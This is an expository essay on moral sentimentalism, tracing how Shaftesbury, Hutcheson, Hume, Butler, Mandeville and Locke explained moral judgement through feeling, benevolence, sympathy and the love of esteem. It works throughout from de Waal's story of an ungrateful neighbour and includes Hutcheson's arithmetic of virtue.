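# Moral sentiments and the explanation of moral judgement

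## What a theory of moral judgement has to explain

Moral sentimentalism is a family of views on which morality is rooted in human feelings, and not in reasoning alone. It took its modern shape in eighteenth-century Britain, in the work of the Earl of Shaftesbury, Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith, and it has drawn new interest since psychologists began to test how much emotion is involved in moral thinking. A moral judgement is a verdict, thought or spoken, that an act, a motive or a character is right, wrong, good or bad. The first sentimentalists mostly wanted to know why people make such judgements, and why they make the ones they do.

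The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) begins with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal's book *The Age of Empathy* (2009) and returns to it in later sections. J., a handyman in a small French seaside town, had a neighbour he barely knew who kept asking him how to put a skylight in a roof. J. went over and worked from morning until late evening, mostly alone because the neighbour was useless with a hammer. The neighbour's wife cooked lunch and ate it with her husband, but neither offered J. any. The labour would normally have cost more than 600 euros, but J. asked for nothing. A few days later the neighbour talked about a scuba diving course that cost about 150 euros and said it would be fun to do it together. J. thought this was the perfect chance for the man to return the favour, so he said he would love to go but did not have the money, and the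 neighbour went without him.

Most people who hear this have a negative feeling towards the neighbour and also think that he treated J. badly. Sentimentalists hold that the feeling somehow underlies the thought, and much depends on how it does so.

### Four questions about one verdict

Explanatory sentimentalists hold that a feeling, or a tendency to feel, ultimately causes people to think that the neighbour did wrong.

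What the thought consists in is a separate question. Thinking that the neighbour did wrong might be like believing that Pluto is a planet, or like wanting to hit a broken computer. Someone who holds the second view, or who thinks the judgement is a belief about feelings, gives a sentimentalist account of the judgement itself.

A theory also has to explain what, if anything, makes the verdict true. The wrongness of the act may be as independent of human beings as Pythagoras's theorem, or it may be more like the disgustingness of rotten food, which is hard to make sense of without creatures who feel disgust. Finally, a theory has to explain how the verdict could be justified to someone who rejects it. Suppose a friend hears the story and says the neighbour owed J. nothing, because J. never named a price. Some sentimentalists think that feelings of the right kind are evidence that the friend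 is mistaken, much as seeing a dog is evidence that there is a dog.

A person can give a sentimentalist answer to one of these questions without giving one to the others. Antti Kauppinen points out in *Sentimentalism* (2012) that thoroughgoing sentimentalists accept all four theses but that one may accept only some, as several philosophers do. Sabine Roeser treats moral emotions as a direct grasp of moral facts, but she takes those facts to be non-natural and not created by human feeling. Christine Tappolet says that admiring Pierre is correct if Pierre really is admirable, a view compatible with realism about value. Shaun Nichols traces the special standing of moral rules to feelings such as distress at suffering, yet he allows that a person can judge by such a rule without feeling anything. An error theorist, who thinks that all moral verdicts are false, could agree with Hume about everything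 that causes them.

So evidence has to be matched to the right question. If an experimenter showed that anger at the neighbour reliably comes before the verdict on him, that would bear on what causes the verdict. It would not show that the verdict is nothing but anger, or resolve the case of the shrugging friend.

### Three demands on a disposition

In Smith's day the word "sentiment" could mean anything from a feeling to an opinion, as Jonathan Bennett remarks in his edition of Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). In this report it means an emotion, feeling or desire, or a standing disposition to have one. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way when the occasion arises, so a person can have one without showing it at the time. For example, an irritable man is still irritable while he is asleep.

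Suppose someone explains the verdict on the neighbour by a disposition to resent ingratitude. Critics reply that this only postpones the question, because the disposition itself needs explaining. How strong this objection is depends on which of three things the critics want to know.

They might have wanted to know the mechanism by which the disposition leads from these facts to this verdict. The reader of de Waal's story has missed no lunch and lost no wages, so the mechanism has to explain why J.'s grievance affects a stranger. Hume and Smith both explained this by sympathy, by which they meant coming to share what another person feels. The mechanism also has to produce a moral verdict and not just a dislike, since people dislike bad weather and dull parties without thinking them wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who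 describes quick movements of liking and disliking in the brain as the source of moral judgements.

Or they might have wanted to know how people came to have this disposition. The early sentimentalists alluded to divine providence, while Haidt appeals to evolution. Someone can explain how the disposition works without explaining its origin, just as an optician can know how eyes focus without having a view on how eyes originated.

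What they most often want, I suspect of many critics, is neither of these but authority. -- 

Authority is a moral judgement's claim to be followed, as distinct from its power to move anyone. The neighbour could accept the whole story about sympathy and evolution, agree that every impartial onlooker would resent him, and still ask why he should care. Mark Johnston worries that saying people would value a thing under certain conditions describes the thing but does not yet commend it. Richard Joyce compares the disapproval of an ideal onlooker to the mockery of drunken Vikings, because a person could learn of either and rationally stay unmoved.

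Part of this last demand belongs to psychology. Moral judgements feel binding whatever one's boss or king says, and a good explanation of them should cover that. Kauppinen doubts that quick flashes of emotion can explain this feeling. Even a successful explanation of why people feel bound, though, would not show that they are.

### The rivals around 1700

The first sentimentalists were arguing against three established positions.

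On one of them, morality is God's command. Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist and perhaps the most influential moralist of the period, granted that people can reason out rules of conduct from each person's concern to stay alive. But he held that these rules have the "Force and Authority of Laws" only if a God governs human affairs, because all law requires a superior. John Locke agreed that nobody can understand duty without a law, or law without a lawmaker who rewards and punishes. Norton (1991), in *Hume, Atheism, and the Autonomy of Morals*, collects these passages along with their corollary that promises and oaths do not bind an atheist. The position is strongest in explaining morality's authority, because it provides a direct answer to the neighbour who asks why he should care.

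Ralph Cudworth, one of the Cambridge Platonists, and the Anglican clergyman Samuel Clarke held instead that morality consists of truths that reason discovers. According to Clarke, eternal relations make acts fit or unfit to their circumstances. He thought these relations were as evident as those between numbers, and that even God could not alter them. *Moral Reason versus Moral Feeling* (Fieser 2001) lists three such relations: equity, benevolence and the worship of God. Equity amounts to the Golden Rule. What I judge reasonable for another to do for me, Clarke wrote, I thereby declare reasonable for me to do for him. Clarke also thought that people who know what is right are, to that extent, already obliged to do it, whatever they feel.

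Thomas Hobbes started from self-interest. As Smith reconstructs his reasoning in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, there is only war without government, and government lasts only while people obey it, so anyone who wants to stay alive learns to applaud whatever keeps society going and to blame whatever threatens it. This mechanism is real and needs no special moral faculty, but it has trouble explaining the judgements of spectators. People who will never meet J. still side with him, and Hutcheson observed that people admire good characters in distant history and despise a traitor even when his treachery benefits them. A Hobbesian can answer that everyone has a stake in favours being returned, though it is doubtful that readers of J.'s story are thinking of their own interests.

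These labels classify answers more accurately than they classify philosophers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hobbes and Locke sometimes ground morality in reason. Pufendorf held that we discover moral rules through reason but that God makes them binding.

### Hume's argument against reason

Hume aimed at the rationalists. His case has two parts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Rationalist Arguments* sets out the first in three steps:

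1. Moral judgements move people to act.
2. Reasoning alone does not.
3. So moral judgements are not conclusions of reasoning.

Hume based the first premise on the common experience that people hold back from acts because they think them unjust. The argument depends mainly on the second premise. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume limits reason to comparing ideas, as in arithmetic, and inferring matters of fact, chiefly causes and effects. Neither moves anyone to act on its own, just as knowing how to fit a skylight does not move someone to fit one unless they want one. Hutcheson had already made the same point, arguing that knowing a hundred stones are more than one will not make a man pile up stones unless he wants a heap, and that knowing a hundred happy people are more than one will not make him work for the hundred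 unless he cares about their happiness.

Hume had a second ground for the premise, which has held up less well than the first. Reason can correct a belief because a belief represents the world and can get it wrong. He thought that a passion represents nothing, so it cannot be true or false and can neither agree with reason nor conflict with it. Many present-day sentimentalists reject this account of emotion, since anger at the neighbour does seem to represent him as having done something to J.

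Hume argues that the distinction between right and wrong cannot come from a mistake, so a rationalist cannot use mistakes to explain what makes an act wrong. If the neighbour thought that J. had already eaten, he was wrong about a fact, and people would excuse him. If he thought that he owed J. nothing, he was mistaken about right and wrong, and that distinction must already exist for him to be mistaken about it.

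The second part of the case is that even if reason could move people, it might be unable to tell them what is right. Hume argues that if reason discovers vice, vice must be either a relation between things or a matter of fact. He uses the example of a tree to argue that it isn't a relation. An acorn drops from an oak, and the sapling grows taller than its parent and kills it. The relations are the same as when a child murders a parent, which Hume counts as the worst form of ingratitude, yet nobody blames the sapling. To argue that vice isn't a fact that reason could discover, he asks the reader to examine a wilful murder and find the vice in it. The reader finds motives, intentions and thoughts, but finds the vice only by looking inward, in a feeling of disapproval. Likewise, one can list the hours, the 600 euros, the lunch and the diving course in J.'s case, but "wrong" will not be a further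 item on the list. Hume also complains that moralists move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step.

The tree example is the weakest part of this argument. Fieser suggests that Clarke could reply that saplings do not act intentionally, and thinks that Clarke wins the exchange. Hume anticipated a similar objection and replied that a will is only a different cause of the same relation. He added that animals have will and appetite, yet commit no crime when they mate with their kin. But ingratitude involves knowing that one has received a benefit, as the neighbour did, and no oak or animal stands in quite that relation to anybody.

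The best rationalist reply targets the argument from motivation and has two parts. The first is that the conclusion does not follow. Moral judgement is a state of mind, while reasoning is a process, and a process that moves nobody might still produce a state that does. Hume allows that beliefs about coming pleasure or pain can move people. To reach his conclusion, he relies on the maxim that "An active principle can never be founded on an inactive", but he does not defend it. Rachel Cohon has proposed that he meant the more modest claim that telling right from wrong and reasoning are two distinct processes.

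The other piece comes from followers of Immanuel Kant. They say Hume's list of two kinds of reasoning leaves out a third, practical reasoning, which sets ends as well as finding means. The objection is fair, but the Kantians then have to say what this reasoning is and show that it yields definite results. They usually propose that an act is wrong if not everyone could consistently adopt the policy behind it. This looks promising in the case of J.'s neighbour, because if everyone took free help and never returned any, people would presumably stop offering it.

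The Kantian test works less well in other cases. Simon Blackburn imagines credit card companies whose only income is interest and late fees. If everyone paid on time to avoid those charges, the companies would fold and nobody could pay a card bill, yet there is nothing wrong with paying on time. Jesse Prinz adds that if everyone kicked children in the street, the practice of kicking children would remain perfectly coherent. Kantians would try to answer Prinz with a further test, which asks what a person could consistently will. Hume therefore showed only that the two kinds of reasoning he recognised do not yield moral judgements, not that reason cannot yield them. His opponents have yet to describe a third kind that sentimentalists will accept.

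Hume also gave reasoning a role in moral judgement. He later wrote that a good deal of it is often needed to get the facts straight and draw the right distinctions before sentiment settles the judgement. His argument against reason doesn't identify which sentiment this is. Hutcheson had proposed a candidate, which he called the moral sense, fifteen years before the *Treatise*.

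## Benevolence and the moral sense

Hutcheson took the idea of a moral sense from Shaftesbury, who introduced it in his *Inquiry Concerning Virtue, or Merit* (1699). Shaftesbury thought that when we judge an action, we mainly judge the motive behind it, such as pity, kindness or gratitude. He called these motives affections. A creature that can form general ideas can think about affections as well as have them, and so comes to like or dislike them. For example, J. spends a day working on his neighbour's roof out of kindness. Someone who hears about it likes J.'s kindness, and this liking is a feeling about a feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shaftesbury called the capacity for these second-order likings the sense of right or wrong. He held that it is innate, that rage or lust can overpower it for a time, and that only contrary habit and custom can displace it.

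Shaftesbury denied that even the kindest dog is virtuous, because it cannot reflect on its own gentleness, like what it finds, and act on that liking. He thought a virtuous creature must do the right thing because it is worthy and honest. On this view, someone who helps out of good nature, without considering whether helping is worthy, is no more virtuous than the dog. Hutcheson dropped this requirement. He thought a virtuous person acts from concern for others and need not think about virtue at all. He could still exclude the dog, because he called a character virtuous only if it included a settled desire for the good of everyone within one's reach, and a dog's affections don't extend that far.

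### Hutcheson's argument for a moral sense

In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), Hutcheson argued by elimination, working through possible explanations for why people approve of some actions and disapprove of others.

He started with self-interest. Suppose two men do you the same service, one because he cares about you and the other because somebody forces him to. You gain equally from both, but you feel quite differently about them. Likewise, people resent a punch but not a falling roof tile, even when the punch does no more damage.

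Defenders of self-interest said that when we judge someone whose actions gain us nothing, we imagine ourselves living at the time and ask whether that person would have helped or harmed us. Hutcheson replied that we would then always side with the winners. Readers of the *Aeneid* ought to love Sinon, whose lies helped the Greeks take Troy, because he would have been very useful to them if they had been Greeks. A passage in Jonathan Bennett's modern-English version of Hutcheson's *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good* adds that people also admire brave attempts that fail and hurt everyone involved, even though they cannot imagine any advantage in them.

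Another answer was that good deeds benefit mankind and everybody gets a small share. Hutcheson replied by imagining a traveller who digs up old Greek treasure. The miser who buried it has done more for this traveller than any hero of antiquity, so on this view the traveller should regard the miser as exceptionally virtuous.

Reasoning was the next possible explanation. Hutcheson granted that a long chain of inferences might show that generosity is good for society, and so for oneself, but he pointed out that people admire generosity as soon as they see it. On its own, this is weak evidence against reasoning, because someone who has learned arithmetic sees at once that seven and five make twelve, and arithmetic is still reasoning. His better argument, which he illustrated with the pile of stones, is that reason alone gives nobody an end to pursue.

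Finally, people do not choose what to approve of. A large enough reward may get a man to cheat an orphan, but it will not make him approve of it, just as a doctor's advice may get him to swallow a foul medicine but will not improve the taste. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* gives another of his illustrations, that nobody can approve of eating grapes as virtuous, however pleasant they are.

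Hutcheson defined a "sense" as any tendency of the mind to receive an idea when an object is present, whether or not we want to. Approval fits this definition, so he concluded that people have a moral sense. He compared it to a good ear for music, since two people can hear the same notes while only one enjoys the harmony. He did not mean that people have an extra organ or any inborn knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* notes that he recognised several other internal senses, including those of beauty and honour. The moral sense differs from these because it responds to actions and motives, and because it makes us love the person who acts as well as giving us pleasure.

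Hutcheson's conclusion that we have a moral sense is weaker than it sounds, because he defines "sense" so broadly that any pleasure that arises involuntarily when we think about something comes from one. He makes a good case that approval is involuntary and does not depend on our own advantage, but he does not show that it comes from a separate faculty. Hume and Smith later tried to explain the same facts by sympathy.

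Hutcheson also claimed that through this sense we approve only of benevolence, the desire for the good of others for their own sake. He tested the claim on the four cardinal virtues. He argued that temperance is merely healthy if it serves neither God nor man, as even a hermit would admit, and that courage that protects nobody would only qualify its owner for Bedlam, the London madhouse. He thought that prudence in one's own interest is no virtue, and that justice with no regard for human good suits a pair of scales better than a person.

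Disagreement between societies did not trouble him much, because he traced it to different beliefs about what does people good. The Spartans cared little for property and wanted hardy, resourceful young men, so they let skilful thieves go unpunished. On this account, the Spartans approved of public benefit, as everyone does, but had an unusual view of what benefited the public.

### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

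In his *Illustrations upon the Moral Sense* (1728), Hutcheson distinguished exciting reasons, which move a person to act, from justifying reasons, which lead people to approve of the act. An exciting reason requires a suitable desire, as in the case of the stones. A justifying reason likewise depends on the moral sense, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The fact that J. saved his neighbour 600 euros counts in J.'s favour only with people who are disposed to approve of kindness.

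Exciting and justifying reasons often diverge, as when people eat one biscuit too many and disapprove of it even while eating. When the two agree, the first still motivates the action and the second supports approval of it. J.'s exciting reason was a wish to help, and our justifying reason for approving of him is that he acted from such a wish, though he need not have thought about approval himself.

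The word "justifying" may suggest more than Hutcheson offers. A justifying reason connects an act with a quality that people in fact approve of. This does not yet answer J.'s neighbour if he asks why he should care what people approve of.

The distinction also poses some difficulty for the argument that Hume later built on Hutcheson's work. Hume's first premise was that moral judgements move people to act. In Hutcheson's scheme, benevolence moves people to act, while a separate part of human nature, the moral sense, lets them approve of benevolence. It therefore seems possible for someone to approve of kindness without being at all kind. Hutcheson would say that nature has given nearly everyone both, which may well be true, but then the link between judging and acting depends on how people happen to be made.

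### The arithmetic of virtue

Hutcheson thought that people already estimate how much benevolence lies behind an action, and he tried to write down the rule they use. Let M be the "moment", or amount, of public good that a person produces, B the person's benevolence and A his or her ability to do good. Then

M = B × A, and so B = M / A.

Marta and Edmund are two invented donors. Marta cleans offices and could do at most 100 units of good for other people this year. She does 60. Edmund owns a shipping line and could do 10,000 units. He does 2,000, by paying for a hospital wing. Dividing the good each does by their ability to do good gives 0.6 for Marta and 0.2 for Edmund.

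These figures still need correcting for self-love, which Hutcheson treated as a second force that can push with benevolence or against it. Call its strength S, and let I = S × A stand for the interest at stake. If self-love helps, then M = (B + S) × A, and its contribution has to come off:

B = (M − I) / A.

If self-love gets in the way, then M = (B − S) × A, and the interest that the person overcame has to go on:

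B = (M + I) / A.

Suppose Edmund would have done only 500 units of good if the hospital had not offered to name the wing after him. Self-love then accounts for 1,500 of his 2,000 units, and his benevolence falls to 500 / 10,000, or 0.05. Marta could have gained 20 units of good for herself by keeping her money, so her benevolence rises to 80 / 100, or 0.8. By this measure, Marta is sixteen times as virtuous as Edmund, although he has done more than thirty times as much good.

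Hutcheson was delighted by results of this kind because they meant that neither poverty nor bad luck could keep anyone from the most heroic virtue. The results also match ordinary judgement. People think better of a small gift when they learn that it was all the giver could afford, but they do not think better of a barren farm when they learn that it yields as much as it can. Hutcheson took this contrast as further evidence that approval does not depend on advantage.

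The formula ranks donors, but Hutcheson had a different rule for choosing between actions. He held that the best action produces "the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers", a phrase that has given him a place in histories of utilitarianism. By that rule, Edmund's hospital wing is much better than Marta's gift.

The calculation assumes that every kind of good can be measured in a single unit, that we can measure what people could have done as well as what they did, and that motives add and subtract like forces. It also requires knowing what Edmund would have given without the offer of his name on the wall, which Edmund himself may not know. Hutcheson conceded that people cannot observe each other's motives, and that a person who never meets an obstacle may be as benevolent as one who overcomes many.

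The scale also has a problem. Hutcheson defined perfect virtue as M = A, which gives a score of 1, and said that nobody can score higher. But if Marta did the full 100 units of good and still gave up 20 of her own, the corrected formula would give her 1.2. He expected readers to find the mathematics "extravagant and wild", and it is useful mostly for showing exactly what he was committed to.

### Is benevolence disguised self-love?

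Psychological egoism, which Hutcheson found in Hobbes and others, implies that nobody is ever benevolent, so B is always zero. Tilley (2016), in *Hutcheson’s Theological Objection to Egoism*, defines it as the view that all our fundamental desires are for benefits to ourselves. A desire is fundamental if we want its object for its own sake. Someone with a headache wants aspirin only as a means to relief, but wants relief for its own sake. The egoist thinks that every chain of desires ends in a desire for some benefit to oneself.

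Tilley distinguishes this from evaluative egoism, the view that we value things only to the extent that they serve our interests. Hutcheson aimed his cases of the roof tile and the buried treasure at evaluative egoism. He had further arguments about desire. One starts from God's rewarding the virtuous, and the others appeal to experience.

Another argument from bribery is that no payment can make you love a person you believe to be cruel, so love does not arise from expecting to gain by it. This refutes the claim that people choose to love others for their own advantage, but few egoists need that claim. A bribe cannot make you hungry either, and hunger is not a desire for someone else's good, so the argument does not show that love is one.

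His argument from compassion is better. If people who pity a sufferer only wanted to end their own distress, they could shut their eyes or walk away, which is usually easier than helping. Often they gather round instead. An egoist could reply that walking away doesn't work because they would still remember the suffering, or that many in the crowd are just curious.

The strongest argument in the early editions concerns parents. A farmer works for his children and expects nothing back. Some philosophers said that he does it for himself, since their happiness gives him pleasure and their misery gives him pain. Hutcheson accepted that parents feel this pleasure and pain, but contrasted the family with a company of merchants. If one partner loses money abroad, the others suffer because they own part of the stock. A father doesn't become hungry when his child is hungry, but the child's hunger pains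 him because he loves the child. His love therefore comes before the shared interest and explains it, so it cannot be a product of that interest.

An egoist can still reply, because some pleasures do not depend on an earlier desire. A baby who tastes sugar for the first time enjoys it without having wanted it, and afterwards wants more. Parents may naturally enjoy their children's laughter, and then try to bring it about for the pleasure it gives them. Hutcheson cannot easily rule this out because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, his own list of senses includes a "publick sense", a natural tendency to be pleased at other people's happiness and uneasy at their misery. If people have such a sense, their pleasure in others' happiness could come before any desire for it.

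To decide between these accounts, we need a case in which the parent will not be there to enjoy anything. Hutcheson added one in a later edition of the *Inquiry*. A man is about to be annihilated, and he can choose in his last instant whether his children, friends or country will be happy or miserable afterwards. He will not experience either outcome, but Hutcheson thought he would care as much as ever.

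The egoist can say that the man wants one last moment of comfort, which requires only that he believe his children will be happy. Suppose he can either have happy children and die thinking them miserable, or have miserable children and die thinking them happy. Many parents would surely choose the first. An egoist who insists that these parents must want some subtler comfort can say the same whatever anyone chooses, so the theory no longer predicts anything.

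So Hutcheson has good grounds for thinking that some desires are not self-interested, which is enough to refute the claim that all of them are. But he wanted to show much more. He extended his argument from parents to neighbours, then to foreigners, and eventually to any rational beings on distant planets, whom he thought we would wish well if we knew of them. Perhaps we would, but wishing someone well takes no effort, so it is poor evidence of a motive strong enough to make us help a neighbour.

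### Butler on injustice and falsehood

Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman and later a bishop, also opposed egoism. He agreed that benevolence is real and that people approve of it, but in his dissertation *Of the Nature of Virtue* (1736) he denied that it is the whole of virtue. If it were, he argued, we would object to injustice and falsehood only when we expected them to cause more misery than happiness. Butler imagined a man who takes the fruits of another's labour by fraud or force and gives them to a third person. The thief expects the third person's pleasure to balance the enjoyment the owner loses and his vexation at losing it, and no other bad consequences follow. Butler thought the act would still plainly be vicious.

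He made a similar point about loyalty. If two men compete for something that would benefit them equally, a stranger should not take sides, but taking the side of a friend or benefactor is a virtue.

Hutcheson could have replied to this. He counted an action's distant effects as well as its near ones, including the danger that other people will take it as a precedent in cases that are not really alike. He used this to explain why laws forbid whole classes of actions even though a few of them would be useful, because people would make too many mistakes if each could judge for himself. A disposition to recoil from all theft and lying might serve the public better than a habit of working out the effects each time. He could also have said that loyalty to friends and benefactors generally does good. He regarded gratitude as a form of benevolence, so he could easily have condemned J.'s neighbour.

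This reply explains why it is useful for people to condemn theft, but it does not show that they condemn it *as* unbenevolent, which is what Hutcheson claimed. In Butler's case the owner's loss and the other man's gain cancel out. Hutcheson himself said that when someone chooses between his own good and another person's, and the good to the whole is equal either way, neither choice shows any lack of benevolence. By the same reasoning, the theft should leave the moral sense unmoved. Yet most people condemn it, and they tend to explain that the goods belonged to the first man. Hutcheson could call their reaction a useful habit that misfires in an artificial example, but he would then have to admit that the moral sense people have responds to more than benevolence.

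Butler seems right about this, but his objection is compatible with a moral sense. It only adds to the list of things that people approve and condemn. Butler himself was content to let others call the moral faculty a sense.

### Approval as empathy with empathy

The contemporary philosopher Michael Slote has revived Hutcheson's emphasis on benevolence without appealing to a special moral sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Slote starts from the warmth of people who act out of empathic concern for others. An onlooker who empathises with such a person feels some of that warmth, and Slote holds that this shared warmth is moral approval. Actions done without empathy show coldness towards others. On this view, we approve of J. because we share the warmth he felt towards his neighbour. Slote keeps Shaftesbury's two levels, a feeling in the agent and a feeling about it in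 the onlooker, but the onlooker needs only an ordinary capacity for empathy.

Jesse Prinz objects that this cannot explain disapproval, because failing to empathise with someone is different from condemning him and does not move people in the same way. The case of J.'s neighbour supports Prinz. If readers merely failed to share any warmth with the neighbour, they would be indifferent to him, but most are annoyed and some would like to tell him so. Slote can point to the neighbour's coldness, but catching his coldness towards J. ought to make us colder towards J. rather than towards the neighbour.

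Julia Driver objects that people with deficits in empathy still make moral judgements. If they do, approval cannot simply consist in empathy. Slote might reply that they borrow their judgements from people who do empathise, but he would then be explaining how a community comes to have its moral views rather than what each person's approval is.

The encyclopedia adds two kinds of case in which approval does not follow empathy. People approve of some acts that involve no empathy, as when a man who feels nothing for his dull uncle visits him in hospital because he promised to. They also disapprove of some acts that come from strong empathy, as when an official feels the warmth that Slote describes for the one patient in front of her and gives him the medicine that would have saved several others across town.

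## The love of esteem

The love of esteem is the desire to have other people think well of us. The nephew who visits his dull uncle in hospital feels nothing for him, but he may hate the idea that his family would think badly of him if he stayed away. Older writers also called this desire the love of fame, honour or praise, and some of them thought it could explain much of what Hutcheson explained by benevolence and the moral sense.

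A change to the story separates several motives that are easy to confuse. Suppose the nephew breaks his promise and stays at home, but a nurse mistakes another visitor for him and tells the family that he came. If he wants praise, he is pleased, because he gets as much as he would have got for going. If he only fears blame, he is relieved, and he would have been just as content if the nurse had said nothing and the family had never asked. If he wants to deserve praise, the mistake doesn't satisfy that desire, and his aunt's compliments may make him feel worse. Pride is pleasure in thinking well of oneself, so he cannot take pride in the visit unless he forgets that he never made it, though he can still be proud of his good name.

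### The law of opinion

In *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1689), Locke wrote that people measure actions against three laws. They use God's law to decide whether an act is a sin, the civil law to decide whether it is a crime, and the "law of opinion or reputation" to decide whether it is a virtue or a vice. A duel, for example, is a sin by God's law and a capital crime in some states, but public opinion in some countries counts it as valour.

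Locke called opinion a law, even though nobody enacts it. He thought that a rule is a law if someone attaches a reward or punishment to it, beyond the natural consequences of the act. A fine for drunkenness would make sobriety a law, but a hangover does not, because it is a natural consequence of drinking. Neighbours can also punish, by thinking badly of someone. When people form a state, they give up the use of force against each other, but they keep the power to think well or badly of one another, and by using it they settle what their town or club will call virtue.

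Locke believed that other people's dislike controls most people better than God's penalties or the courts do. They seldom think about God's penalties, and when they do, they hope to make their peace with him later. They also expect to escape the courts. But nobody who offends the company he keeps escapes its dislike. Locke doubted that one person in ten thousand could put up with that dislike for long, and called it "a Burthen too heavy for humane Sufferance".

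Stuart-Buttle (2017), in *A burthen too heavy for humane sufferance*, reads this as part of Locke's answer to Hobbes, who had argued that people cannot agree about good and evil until a sovereign decides for them. Wanting their neighbours' good opinion gives people a reason to do what their neighbours like, so a rough agreement about right and wrong can develop before there is any government. Locke also explained why different societies praise many of the same things. People everywhere gain from honesty in others, so they praise it, and even those who cheat condemn cheating in others.

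As Stuart-Buttle stresses, Locke used esteem to explain how people come to agree on what they call virtue and why they conform to it, but he still held that morality gets its authority from God.

### Flattery and pride

Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician who settled in London, tried to explain morality among people who did not know the true God. His essay *An Enquiry into the Origin of Moral Virtue* was published in 1714 in *The Fable of the Bees*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville*, the essay attributes our ideas of virtue to skilful politicians who used pride and shame.

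Mandeville supposed that people in their natural state follow their own inclinations and give no thought to anyone else. To govern them, lawgivers had to persuade them to restrain themselves, which people will not do without a reward. No ruler could pay everybody for every act of self-denial, so the lawgivers chose praise, which cost nothing. They had noticed that even the most savage people enjoy praise and even the lowest resent contempt. They told people that reason raised them far above the animals, then divided mankind into abject creatures who chase every pleasure and noble ones who master their appetites for the public good.

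In Mandeville's account, pride led the fiercest and most determined people to take up self-denial so that they could count themselves among the noble. Others lacked the strength for it but were ashamed to admit this, so they hid their failings and praised self-denial as loudly as anyone. Even the most selfish had a reason to praise it, because they benefited when their neighbours were unselfish. Eventually they all agreed to use "vice" for gratifying an appetite without regard to the public. They used "virtue" for acting against one's natural impulses, to benefit others or to master one's own passions, out of an ambition to be good. Mandeville concluded that moral virtues are "the Political Offspring which Flattery begot upon Pride".

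He illustrated this with a scene from the nursery. A little girl makes a clumsy curtsy, and her nurse and the maids praise her extravagantly as a fine lady. Her older sister, who curtsies much better, is indignant until someone whispers that they are only saying it to please her sister. The older girl then joins in and exaggerates even more. The little girl soon learns to curtsy, even though the compliments are false.

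Mandeville admitted that his history was only what might have happened, so it is no great objection that nobody can name the politicians. He wanted to explain why people who care only about themselves restrain their appetites and call this restraint virtue, which leaves open whether self-denial really is good. He took pride and shame to be part of human nature, not inventions of the politicians. He also denied that pagan religion could have led people to restrain themselves. The Greeks and Romans told disgraceful stories about their gods and still produced models of courage, which he attributed to their triumphs, monuments and crowns.

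### Hutcheson's priority argument

Hutcheson agreed that the love of esteem is natural, and that people enjoy a good opinion even when they expect nothing else from it. But he thought that anyone who traced morality to it had things in the wrong order. His argument runs:

1. To value esteem, I must take other people to approve of something in me.
2. Their approval is already a moral judgement.
3. So the love of esteem presupposes moral judgement, and cannot be its source.

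Hutcheson supported the first premise by pointing out that honour is more than fame. Everyone in town may know a man as a miser, but this does him no honour. Shame is also more than a fear of losing money or customers, because a merchant who loses money in a good cause may be proud of it.

To show that approval is moral, Hutcheson returned to his cases of the useful traitor and the forced favour. People honour neither, though they do honour a brave attempt that fails. He inferred that people honour an excellence in public spirit itself, which they must be able to recognise before they can honour anyone for it.

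He then used the same point against Mandeville. If a state offered statues and titles to great musicians, many people would take up music, but these honours would not give anyone a good ear. Similarly, a statue of a hero may give selfish people a motive to imitate him, but it cannot make them admire him. If they cared only about their own fame, they would see other public-spirited people as rivals and dislike them.

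### Can esteem start without morality?

The doubtful premise is that approval is already moral. People want others to find them funny, good-looking or clever at chess, and these are not moral verdicts. Hutcheson knew that people are proud of their knowledge and strength. He argued that others esteem such abilities because they presume that their possessors will use them well, but it is hard to believe that this is why people esteem skill at chess. He could reserve "honour" for esteem of a person's moral character, but then he would have shown only that people who want to seem morally good must have some idea of moral goodness, and Mandeville could agree with that.

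His reply to the story about the curtsy causes him more trouble. He wrote that small children behave as adults want because they are good-natured, like to please and love praise, and that they see no excellence in the behaviour itself. He meant this to show that learning manners is unlike acquiring morals, but it also means that a child can love praise before she makes any moral judgement about what she is doing. The adults may be making one, but that leaves unexplained how they came to do so.

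In an imaginary fishing village, nobody yet makes moral judgements. Anna shares her catch, and her neighbours like having her around because they eat better. She enjoys being liked and shares again so that they will keep liking her. Other people see how popular she is and copy her. After some years, parents praise their children for sharing and grumble about families who don't. Every step requires only self-interest, liking other people and wanting to be liked, yet the village now has something that looks a lot like praise and blame.

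Hutcheson could reply that this esteem still isn't moral approval. If the villagers esteem whoever feeds them, they should esteem Anna no more than a woman who shares because her brother threatens her. They should also have no opinion of a stingy fisherman on a distant coast. The woman's case is easier to answer, because someone who shares willingly will probably do it again, so the villagers have a selfish reason to care about motives. The fisherman's case is harder because they gain nothing by disapproving of him. Something other than usefulness has to explain why they do, and Hume and Smith thought it was sympathy.

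The priority argument still supports a smaller claim, that some response other than the love of esteem must first determine what people like. If everyone in the village wanted only esteem, and esteemed only whatever the others esteemed, nobody could do anything to earn it. The first response could be a moral sense, but it could also be hunger, gratitude or sympathy.

### Hume on the love of fame

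In the *Treatise*, Hume explained the pleasure of praise by sympathy, so he did not need to treat the love of esteem as basic. A woman whose colleagues admire her comes to share their admiration, and so feels more pride in herself. The effect is strongest when she respects her colleagues and already partly agrees with them. People take much less pleasure in praise for qualities they do not value in themselves. A plain soldier, for example, cares little whether anyone thinks him eloquent. Unlike many moralists, Hume approved of a certain amount of pride, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* lists it among the natural virtues in his theory, along with kindness and courage.

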